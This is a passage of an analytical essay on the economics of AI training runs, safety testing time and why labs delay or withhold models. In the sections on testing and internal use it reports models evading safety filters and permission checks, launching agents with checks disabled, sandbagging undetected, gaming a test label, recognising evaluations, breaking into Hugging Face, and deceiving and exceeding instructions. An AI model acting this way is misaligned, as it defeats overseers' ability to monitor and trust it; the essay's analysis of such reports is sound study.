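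People who want to slow AI development make the same assumption. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs move computing from capabilities research to customers and safety work. In their illustration, the share for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing, and the company expects that division to change if labs agree to slow down together. These are descriptions and plans. A record of a lab that stopped a large run and reused its chips elsewhere the next day would be better evidence, but the lab already moves chips between uses in its normal business.

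If customers are waiting for capacity, using the chips to serve them may bring in more than the rent. Kahn's figures imply that Anthropic earned nearly $7 of revenue in the first half of 2026 for every dollar it spent on computing to serve customers. The next dollar would earn less than this average but could still earn more than a dollar, which would raise R and strengthen the case for stopping.

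#### What a checkpoint is worth

A lab that stops a run keeps its checkpoints and may be able to build a useful product from one. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some evidence for this from Kaplan's data. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. The improvement seems to have come from later training. All three may have started from the same pretrained model, though similar losses don't prove it.

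The LessWrong commenter also guesses that labs continue pretraining from earlier checkpoints instead of always starting from scratch. If so, a lab that stops one line of training can return to an earlier checkpoint and try another. However, the Sonnet models are evidence about finished pretraining, and a half-pretrained model is presumably worth less.

A checkpoint also loses value as training methods improve. According to a guess in the same reply, the methods that became available in 2026 achieve the same result with about a third of the computing. A lab with such methods could match a checkpoint that cost $70 million by spending about $23 million on a new run. A checkpoint therefore loses little of its value during a pause of a few weeks, but could lose most of it during a pause of a year.

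#### The film and the run compared

The table compares the invented $20 million film from earlier, halfway through its shoot, with the half-finished run under three assumptions. Two of them include a guess that the checkpoint is worth half of the $70 million it cost to produce.

| Project at the halfway point | R | S | Lowest V that justifies finishing | As a share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
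| The film | $8 million | −$3 million | $5 million | 25% |
| The run, with other work for the chips | $70 million | $35 million | $105 million | 75% |
| The run, with a worthless checkpoint | $70 million | $0 | $70 million | 50% |
| The run, with chips that would otherwise sit idle | About $0 | $35 million | About $35 million | 25% |

The producer should finish the film unless forecast receipts fall below a quarter of its budget. In the second row, the lab should stop the run if the model's expected value falls below three-quarters of the run's cost, so it should stop on much milder bad news than the producer would. Even if the checkpoint is worthless, the lab should stop if the expected value falls below half the run's cost, which is twice the film's threshold.

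A model expected to earn billions easily exceeds all of these thresholds. The lab would probably finish the run, and its reason would be the expected earnings, whether or not the first half of the run had cost anything.

The lab also gets regular updates on the run. Kaplan writes that pretraining loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But that forecast doesn't show how the model will behave, especially as reinforcement learning comes afterwards. So a lab could abandon the run fairly cheaply at the halfway point but might not yet know of a reason to.

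### If the chips have nothing else to do

A training run most resembles a film shoot in the last row of the table. Gan notes that Anthropic also warns investors that its needs may change, leaving it with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly. Computing capacity built for training might be an example once the training is over. If nobody else can use the chips, finishing the run costs little more than the electricity, and the lab should accept almost any useful result. Its threshold falls to 25% of the run's cost, the same as the film's.

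This could happen just when a lab is in trouble. If customers leave, the capacity that served them becomes idle, and another training run looks nearly free. But those customers may be less interested in the new model, which would lower V too. Idle capacity is also only a reason to finish *training*, and a lab that has it is as free as any other not to release the model.

The ability to move chips between uses reduces the loss from abandoning a run, but it may increase the loss from slowing down all of a lab's research. Gan models a lab that puts half of its computing into capability research, 5% into safety research and the rest into serving customers. At full speed, its research reaches a fixed endpoint after eighteen months, and the lab can then use its research chips to serve customers. Slowing the research delays that switch. Customers lose a lot from the delay if they could have used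 the chips at once; otherwise, they lose only the time they spend waiting for better models.

The size of that expense depends on how much computing goes to research. In Gan's model, once research uses more than about 64% of computing, taking computing from capability research is a cheaper way to fund safety work than taking it from customers, because a cut of a given size slows a large research programme proportionally less. This holds even if customers could use every chip that research would later free. In Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of computing spending is for uses other than serving paying customers, though some of this may not be for research. Gan also assumes that a regulator makes these choices and that the danger ends once research reaches its endpoint.

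### Revenue from whichever model can supply it

Kahn quotes the company's prospectus: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". The company needs the revenue to meet its commitments, and the quotation shows this pressure more clearly than the cost of any training run does.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. If holding back a new model had cost the company a tenth of this growth, it would have lost $540 million of revenue in three months, nearly four times the estimated cost of the run. Waiting would be expensive even for executives who ignored sunk costs, because the company would be giving up future revenue.

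Old models probably can't supply the growth indefinitely. Nolan reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. If a competitor releases something better, many customers can switch almost immediately.

But a lab can pay its suppliers with revenue from any of its models. It could hold back its strongest model and sell an older one, or a cheaper one distilled from the strongest. An independent producer with only one film to deliver doesn't have that option.

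Anthropic could also probably afford to hold back one model for several months. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the $70.7 billion it must pay on its commitments over the following year. It has other bills too, and the commitments get larger. If the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 includes the first year's $70.7 billion, the remainder averages about $117 billion a year. Holding back every new model for several years would be much harder, unless its competitors did the same.

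### When the money becomes binding

Most of the money becomes binding when the lab signs for capacity, which can be years before it starts the run that will use it. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense. A twenty-year lease could cover twenty-six nine-month runs in succession, and nobody can know at signing what most of them will be for. But under a contract like the first SpaceX agreement, the lab is bound only for the next ninety days, however large the advertised total.

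By comparison, little changes on the day the run starts. A lab that postpones a run, as Anthropic has done with a pretraining run now due in January 2027, still owes the rent but can use the chips for other work in the meantime. Once the run starts, it displaces that work week by week, and the lab can stop it at any time to free the chips.

On an independent film, the financiers usually sign shortly before the cameras start, so the first day of shooting is roughly when the money is committed. A lab commits most of the money for a training run well before the run starts. Someone who waits until the first day of training to question the spending is too late to change most of it, but still has plenty of time to influence what the lab does with the model.

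## Safety evaluation between the end of training and release

A lab can do much of its safety evaluation while the model is still training, and only the part left until training ends delays the release.

### Which tests can start early

Labs describe their tests in *system cards*, long documents they publish with each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same trained model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic generally tests several checkpoints during training, then bases its final judgement on the version it intends to release and the trend across earlier checkpoints.

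Tests of what a model knows can start early. Anthropic had experts in biology and chemistry test how much the model could help someone plan a catastrophic attack. They mostly used an earlier "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards, so that refusals wouldn't hide what it knew. Presumably this also let them begin before the final version existed. But the version they tested differed slightly from the one customers got. The experts found that the model made over-optimistic plans and guessed at figures, and Anthropic says these faults may be worse in the helpful-only version. If so, the tests slightly understated how dangerous the finished model is.

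Tests of behaviour and safeguards have to come later. Post-training can change how readily a model refuses a request or misleads a user, so a good result from an early checkpoint may not hold for the final model. To test safeguards, evaluators also need the model and its filters set up as customers will get them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some idea of how long the harder tests take. OpenAI told Astra to break into a widely used browser without human guidance. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts supervising it then realised the test browser lacked some normal protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours.

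| Subject of the test | Version it needs | Who runs it | Time, where published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge, by automated test | Checkpoints, then the release candidate | Mostly the lab | Rarely given |
| Dangerous knowledge, with human experts | Often an earlier helpful-only version | The lab and outside experts | 16 hours for one Anthropic exercise with biologists, before grading |
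| Hacking of well-defended software | A late version | The lab and security firms | 41 hours for Astra's browser attack |
| Ability to do AI research | A late version | The lab and outside evaluators | Ten business days of outside access to Mythos 5.1 |
| Behaviour | The release candidate, and use by the lab's staff | Mostly the lab | Rarely given |
| Safeguards | The set-up that customers will get | The lab, outside testers and government institutes | Some tests start again after each fix |

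### Who tests and who decides

Anthropic runs most of its own evaluations. METR, an independent evaluator, had the ten business days shown in the table and ran a small number of tests on Mythos 5.1. It based most of its assessment on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

OpenAI gave early versions of Astra to SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and to Irregular, a security company. Government institutes also take part in testing. OpenAI reports that in an earlier round, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to fixes.

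These testers advise the lab, which decides whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership approved Astra's safeguards for release after a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group.

Companies' written policies leave them a lot of discretion at this stage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" about serious steps such as pausing development, and it is unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

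### Why the last tests get squeezed

A test that runs during training uses computing and staff time but doesn't delay the release. Once training is over, an extra day of testing can mean a day without sales. Tests that need the finished model therefore happen when delay costs the lab most.

If the launch date is fixed, a training delay shortens the time left for safety testing. Suppose a lab plans to finish training three weeks before launch and spend those weeks testing. If training overruns by ten days, the testers have eleven days left. If they find a problem on the eighth day, the lab has three days to fix it and test the fix.

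Something like this seems to have happened with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI fixed a weakness in its safeguards and said its own tests confirmed that the final set-up blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) for cyberattacks. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly check the final set-up. The safeguards may have worked, but customers had to rely on OpenAI's claim that they did.

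### Reports of shorter testing

The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date set by its leaders, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. A member of the team responsible said that a week was enough to complete the tests but that it "was just not the best way to do it". OpenAI's spokesperson denied cutting corners, said the company had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and promised more time in future.

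Other testing of GPT-4o took much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes more than 100 outside testers who worked with successive versions from early March to late June. This counts against the idea that OpenAI tested the model for only a week, but some of this testing took place after the launch.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. GPT-4 was tested for six months and the new o3 model for days, according to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) says the report drew on eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester calling the change "reckless". A former employee also objected to OpenAI testing checkpoints instead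 of the models it released.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report a week later, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

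Complaints about testing time continued in 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published on 24 July, reports that some outside testers were getting days where they used to get weeks. They often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on usage, which made those days less useful. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that labs give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". The article gives no reply from any lab about testing time.

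All these reports rely on testers' accounts, many of them anonymous, and labs don't publish calendars that could confirm or refute them. METR's experience doesn't show a steady decline. In 2025 it received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release, but later that year it had access to GPT-5 four weeks before release. In 2026 it had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, which falls between the two, although that figure is the length of access and not how long before release it began. Testing time has probably fallen a long way since GPT-4, but for later models it seems to vary by model and tester.

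### Whether automated testing can replace the time

OpenAI's reply about automation is worth taking seriously because calendar time is an imperfect measure of testing. A lab that runs a thousand automated tests at once can do in a day what once took months. A lab that tests continuously during training will also find fewer surprises in the final version. GPT-4 may have needed six months of testing partly because OpenAI was still working out how to test such a model.

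Some work is harder to speed up, such as checking that a test measures what it is supposed to. In one OpenAI test, the model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Staff who analysed the transcripts found that some checkpoints had worked out that there was only one from a label in the test software containing "single_true". An automated system that recorded only the scores would have missed this. OpenAI also corrected its published scores for Astra on a set of health questions nearly three weeks after release, because it had set up the test wrongly.

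The models are also getting harder to test. Chan told Axios that they cheat more and increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform on a test, could do so without its monitors detecting it. A quick test that once gave a reliable answer may now require people to check whether the model was trying.

Automation therefore justifies some of the reduction, particularly for tests that labs repeat on every checkpoint. The justification is weaker for outside testers who get a few days of capped access, because they can't run tests during training unless the lab lets them.

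### When waiting pays

Suppose a lab could release a model today or test it for another *t* weeks. Releasing it today carries a probability p₀ of a harmful event, and waiting reduces this to p₁. The event would do harm worth H, of which the lab bears a share λ through damages, fines and lost business. Waiting loses the lab revenue of L. For a lab that cares only about its own finances, waiting pays if

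λ(p₀ − p₁)H > L

The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. A model will earn $5 billion over 26 weeks, or about $192 million a week, so a two-week delay loses about $385 million. Waiting reduces the chance of a $20 billion harm from 3% to 1%, which lowers the expected harm by $400 million. If the lab bears all the harm, waiting leaves it $15 million better off. If it bears half, waiting saves it only $200 million and leaves it $185 million worse off, so it releases the model today.

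Strictly, L should be lost profit, because a lab that delays a model also avoids the cost of serving it. Customers may also keep paying for an older model during the delay. If either effect halved the loss to about $192 million, the lab that bears half the harm would narrowly favor waiting. The gain from waiting also depends on the lab acting on what it learns, as with a film's test screenings.

How the benefit is spread over the two weeks also matters. If the first week reduces the risk from 3% to 1.4% and the second from 1.4% to 1%, the first saves $320 million and the second only $80 million. In that case, even a lab that bears all the harm should stop after one week. So a lab may sometimes be right to shorten its testing, if the tests it drops were unlikely to find much.

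The cost of training appears nowhere in this calculation, just as a film's production cost has no place in the decision to release it.

### Rivals and short product lives

A two-week delay loses $385 million only if those two weeks of sales are never recovered. This is roughly the case when a newer model, from a competitor or the lab itself, will take the customers on the same date whether or not the lab delays. A lab without rivals could start and end sales two weeks later and receive the same $5 billion. At 10% annual interest, receiving it two weeks later would cost about $19 million.

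The table changes only how long the model in the example earns its $5 billion and whether the end date is fixed.

| Period in which the model earns $5 billion | Loss from a two-week delay | Share of the harm the lab must bear for waiting to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks, with a fixed end date | $833 million | Waiting never pays |
| 26 weeks, with a fixed end date | $385 million | 96% |
| 52 weeks, with a fixed end date | $192 million | 48% |
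| 26 weeks, starting whenever the lab launches | $19 million | 5% |

The danger and cost of the model are the same in the first and last rows. Yet a lab in the first row would release the model at once even if the lab bore all of the harm, while a lab in the last row would wait even if it bore very little of the harm.

Leading models are soon matched or overtaken. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 24 July, it reported that Claude Opus 5 was comparable to Fable 5 on many tests and sometimes ahead. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, twelve weeks after Fable 5. The first row probably exaggerates the effect, since customers don't all leave an old model on the day a better one appears. But a two-week delay would still have cut Fable 5's time before its direct successor by a sixth.

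Competing models can appear within days of each other, as when OpenAI released Astra two days after Fable 5.1. Willison (2026) quotes the testing company Artificial Analysis as placing Astra five points behind Fable 5.1 on its general index, level with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did better on coding agents and cost less than half as much per task as Fable 5 for the same score. OpenAI could still sell Astra on price, but a lab in that position would understandably not want to delay release by another two weeks. The Financial Times's sources also attributed the shorter testing in 2025 to competition, naming Meta, Google and xAI.

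A rival's release can reduce the benefit of waiting as well as increase what a lab loses by waiting. If criminals can already use a competitor's equally capable model, holding back another one prevents less harm, so p₀ − p₁ is smaller. This argument has some merit, but each lab can make it about the others. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies' policies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could let standards fall across the industry.

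### Harm that other people bear

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) examines why companies take too little care, and gives several reasons why an AI lab might bear only part of the harm it causes. One is that a company can't pay out more than it has, which lawyers call being *judgment-proof*. If a lab worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of damage, it can pay for at most a tenth, so λ is at most 10%, leaving aside harm to the lab's reputation. Such a lab has no more financial reason to avoid a $5 trillion disaster than a $500 billion one.

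Companies may also expect the government to rescue them. Trout suggests that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, would damage the whole industry's reputation. Some of the harm would then fall on the careless lab's competitors, so the lab has less reason to prevent such an accident.

Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and he proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophes. The point about λ doesn't depend on that proposal, because courts, fines or public anger could also raise a lab's share of the harm, provided someone can trace the harm to the lab's model.

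Even if a lab bore 100% of the harm its model caused, it wouldn't necessarily make the best decision for everyone, because a delay also keeps customers from using a better model. But the lab would lose its main reason to put other people at risk.

### Looking for a sunk-cost effect

A lab's leaders might still be reluctant to waste the money already spent on a model, apart from any concern about lost revenue. Experiments on sunk costs make a small effect plausible, but it would be difficult to show inside a lab. Expensive models tend to be the strongest, so they also earn more and have more competitors trying to match them. A lab that rushed its most expensive models might be responding to revenue and competition rather than to the money already spent.

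An accidental overrun would be a better test. Suppose hardware failures add $100 million to the cost of a training run without improving the model, and the lab has enough cash to absorb the loss. If the lab then accepts weaker safety results than it did for a similar model without an overrun, sunk cost is a likely explanation. Messages or minutes would also be evidence if they show executives citing the run's cost as a reason to release, unless the executives were really talking about future sales.

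A lab could cheaply test whether a model's cost influences its release reviewers. It could give them all the same evaluation results and revenue forecast, tell half that the model cost $100 million and the other half that it cost $1 billion, and ask whether to release it. If the second group were more willing to release the model, the lab would have a good reason to keep the cost from the people who decide.

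No evidence of these kinds seems to be public. The accounts of rushed testing attribute it to competitors and launch dates, and Trout's summary of the industry's psychological biases mentions overconfidence but not sunk cost. This is only weak evidence that the effect is absent, because outsiders see little of how labs decide, and an executive who hates to waste a model may sincerely describe that reluctance as worry about competitors.

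OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o is some evidence against a sunk-cost explanation of the launch. The team testing the model expected to be short of time, so in April 2024 it agreed with OpenAI's leaders that the company would launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. OpenAI was therefore prepared to set aside its most recent training to keep the launch date. It seems to have been much more committed to launching something in May than to releasing the particular model it had just paid to train.

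Training costs could still matter indirectly. A lab that has spent most of its cash on a run may be unable to survive a delay that a richer lab could easily withstand. Trout includes such financial distress among the things that distort companies' decisions. More funding would relieve this pressure, because it comes from upcoming bills, but leaders with plenty of money could still be unwilling to write off an expensive model.

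### Use inside the lab before testing is complete

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that the danger from a model can begin well before release. Employees might misuse a powerful model, outsiders might steal it, and the model itself might pursue goals nobody intended while the lab is training or using it. METR recommends that labs test for dangerous capabilities before many of their staff start using a model, and try to forecast those capabilities before training.

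In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. A longer evaluation before release would not have prevented this, because the break-in happened during the evaluation. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, wrote afterwards in a post quoted by Axios that external deployment was "just no longer the important barrier for harm".

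Labs also evaluate a model by using it internally. Anthropic says its most important reason for concluding that Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace its researchers was that they had used it extensively and it didn't come close. It could hardly have learned this before letting staff use the model. Its monitoring during that period caught the model, in rare cases, working around safety filters or broken permission checks and, very rarely, starting other agents with those checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored, though that could still mean nearly a thousand cases in ten million responses. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task each time.

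OpenAI has tested its models earlier since the Hugging Face incident. Astra models must now pass behavioural tests before staff can use them widely as coding agents, and each model begins with a period of restricted use. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes monitoring during training. If the monitoring system raises its most serious alarm and staff can't show within thirty minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers.

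Delaying internal use of a model reduces these risks, but delaying only its release does not if staff keep using it in the meantime. A lab that delays internal use gives up the model's help with research instead of revenue from sales. That may be a smaller loss, but a lab that relies on its models to build the next ones could find it nearly as hard to wait, and outsiders are less likely to notice if it doesn't wait.

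METR points out that a lab can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use, but someone can still steal a model in storage. The lab therefore needs its security in place before training produces anything worth stealing, however long it plans to spend on evaluation afterwards.

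## Trained models that were delayed, restricted, withheld or withdrawn

The table lists thirteen public cases since 2019 in which a lab delayed, restricted, withheld or withdrew a model, sometimes because a government told it to. Labs would almost never hold back a finished model if starting a training run committed them to releasing it.

| Model | End of training | What the lab did | How long | Stated reason | Who decided |
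|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | By February 2019 | Released smaller versions first | Nearly nine months | People might use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text | OpenAI |
| First Claude | Spring 2022 | Kept it for safety research, then launched a later version | About a year | Research came before public release | Anthropic |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | Tested and revised it before launch | About seven months | Safety | OpenAI |
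| GPT-4.5 | By February 2025 | Removed it from the programming interface | For good, from July 2025 | A cheaper model did similar work | OpenAI |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Reportedly by mid-2025 | Postponed it repeatedly and apparently never released it | Indefinitely | None given; press reports blamed weak results | Meta |
| gpt-oss (open weights) | Not public | Postponed it twice, then released it | About two months | First a research discovery, then more safety tests | OpenAI |
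| Claude Mythos Preview | By April 2026 | Offered it only to selected organisations | Since 7 April 2026 | Its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | By June 2026 | Disabled them, then restored them | 19 days | Ways around their safeguards | US Commerce Department |
| GPT-5.6 | By June 2026 | Limited it to about 20 approved companies | 13 days | Security | OpenAI, at the White House's request |
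| GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 | Paused it, then released it with its strongest hacking abilities restricted | About a month for the pause | Its hacking ability | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By September 2026 | Cancelled the launch | For good | Deception and exceeding its instructions | OpenAI |
| New Anthropic models, unnamed | Not public | Paused general release | No end date announced in November 2026 | Misuse filters were not good enough | Anthropic |
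| One Anthropic model, unnamed | Not public | Delayed full internal deployment | Not public | Testing and monitoring needed more work | Anthropic |

Seven of the thirteen models reached general release, counting the later version of Claude. Three never went on general sale, so finishing a model does not strictly commit a lab to releasing it. The seven releases are weak evidence that past spending pushes labs toward release. A lab that ignored past spending would also release most of the models it delays, because a model is usually worth selling once it is fixed. The reasons for each delay are more informative than the number of releases.

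### Weak results and high running costs

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while it was still training the model. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters, making it one of the largest models any company had described publicly. In May, the press reported that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release, and that the company had moved the date from April to June and then to the autumn or later. By July, Meta had reportedly finished training Behemoth and stopped testing it, and the leaders of its new AI lab were discussing a different model.

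Meta had trained Llama 4 Maverick, a smaller model that it released in April, partly on Behemoth's outputs. It therefore presumably lost less by abandoning Behemoth than the model's size suggests.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is the clearest commercial case of a withdrawn model. OpenAI called it its largest model when it launched in February 2025, and charged developers $75 per million input tokens (word fragments). In April it released GPT-4.1, which did as well or better on many tasks at $2 per million, and announced that it would end developers' access to GPT-4.5 in July. Some ChatGPT subscribers kept access for longer. OpenAI said it needed the computing capacity for other things, whereas a company trying to justify what it had spent on the model would have kept selling it.

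### The early safety cases

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only the smallest version, then larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, remembers it, as many people do, as a model OpenAI "famously didn't release". In August 2019 two graduate students published their own copy of the full model, which they said anyone could reproduce with about $50,000 of computing. After that, further delay could prevent less harm. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

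OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it in March 2023. Microsoft, its largest investor, was already using a version in its Bing search engine in February, so the model was reaching the public before the testing period officially ended.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of launching it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and quickly gained an enormous audience. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and what the public could already use had narrowed. The delay is the best early evidence that training a model does not commit a lab to releasing it, since Anthropic had no other product to sell in the meantime. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial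 lead" for the sake of its mission. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim fairly describes 2022. However, Anthropic was then a young company with small computing bills, and it would find a year without a product much harder now.

OpenAI planned to release an open-weight model in June 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first postponed it because researchers had found something "unexpected and quite amazing", then postponed it again on 11 July for further safety tests, noting that the company could not withdraw the weights once it had published them. OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve, and released the open-weight model on 5 August. A few months earlier, testers had complained that they got only days to examine o3, which OpenAI kept on its own computers. One explanation for the difference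 is that OpenAI was more willing to wait when it could not reverse a release.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not put the model on general sale. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports Anthropic's stated reason, that the model was "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting weaknesses in existing software. Anthropic published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it wasn't making commercially available.

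InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a consortium access to the model under the name Project Glasswing. The aim was to repair important software before attackers had anything similar. The members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, according to WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models. Google Cloud also offered the model to selected customers.

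The organisations with access to Claude Mythos Preview had to pay for it. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a guide from a software vendor, counts 12 founding organisations and about 40 others that run critical infrastructure. It gives the price as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.7.

If all 52 organisations bought access, each would have to spend about $2.7 million to cover the estimated $140 million cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic would also have to pay to run the model, and Mythos Preview may have cost more than $140 million to train. But $2.7 million is not much for Microsoft or JPMorganChase, particularly if the model finds a serious flaw in their systems. A restricted sale can therefore recover a significant part of a model's cost. *Batgirl*, by contrast, gave Warner Bros. little besides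 a tax deduction after the studio shelved it.

The restriction may also have suited Anthropic because the company was short of computing capacity and the model, given its high price, was presumably expensive to run. Anthropic might have had to ration access even if the model had been harmless. Withholding it therefore probably cost the company less than the model's potential sales suggest, though the safety reason could still be true.

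Anthropic permanently withheld Mythos Preview from the public, but it only delayed public access to similarly capable models while it built better safeguards. WaveSpeed quotes Anthropic as saying that its eventual goal was to let users safely deploy "Mythos-class models at scale", and the company launched Claude Fable 5 about two months later. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a personal reference page, by September anyone could use Fable 5.1 for $10 and $50 per million tokens, 40% of the preview's price, while Mythos Preview was still limited to Glasswing partners.

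### When the government decides

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have access to the Fable or Mythos models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed it. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, presumably because it couldn't quickly check every user's nationality.

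The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* relies on Anthropic's account that officials were worried about reported jailbreaks. S&P Global (2026) reports that a Commerce Department official later told Congress the decision had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to DW, so it restricted internal use as well as sales. Anthropic could still sell its older models.

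Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, and global access to Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The model had lost 19 of the 84 days, nearly a quarter, between its launch and the release of its direct successor. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was unclear what changes or assurances had satisfied the officials, so it is hard to tell whether the interruption made anyone safer.

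On 25 June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios reports that this was the first time the American government had asked a domestic AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI gave about 20 companies a preview the next day and expected to add more the following week, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It told the government which companies they were and said it would keep testing the model with them, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request*.

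A Commerce Department centre tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The administration then lifted the restrictions (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026), and OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July. OpenAI had said a staggered launch was not its preferred approach. In theory, it could have refused the government's request, but the government had forced a competitor's models offline less than two weeks earlier.

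These two cases are weak evidence of a lab's own willingness to hold back a model, because the pressure came from outside. They show that a lab can withdraw a released model at once if the model runs only on its own computers, though withdrawal doesn't undo any harm people have done with it.

### GPT-6 Astra and its cancelled successor

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was slowing the development and release of new models because of worries about security and alignment. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that the company had halted training on one of them, apparently GPT-6 Astra. So a lab can stop a run partway through, although OpenAI evidently resumed this one.

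OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, says that Astra was the first model the company placed at the "Critical" level for hacking under its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reports that OpenAI decided to release Astra broadly but give only a limited group of testers its full hacking abilities. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, adds that the Hugging Face break-in had made the company especially cautious.

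The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), which begins *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, adds that OpenAI released the model anyway because it took "years of research and big bets". If OpenAI gave this as its reason, it would be the most explicit sunk-cost argument any lab has made for a release. But companies say similar things at most launches to explain how they built a product, and the headline writer may have added the "because". The headline is therefore only weak evidence that past investment influenced the release, though it would be worth checking against OpenAI's internal discussions if they ever become public.

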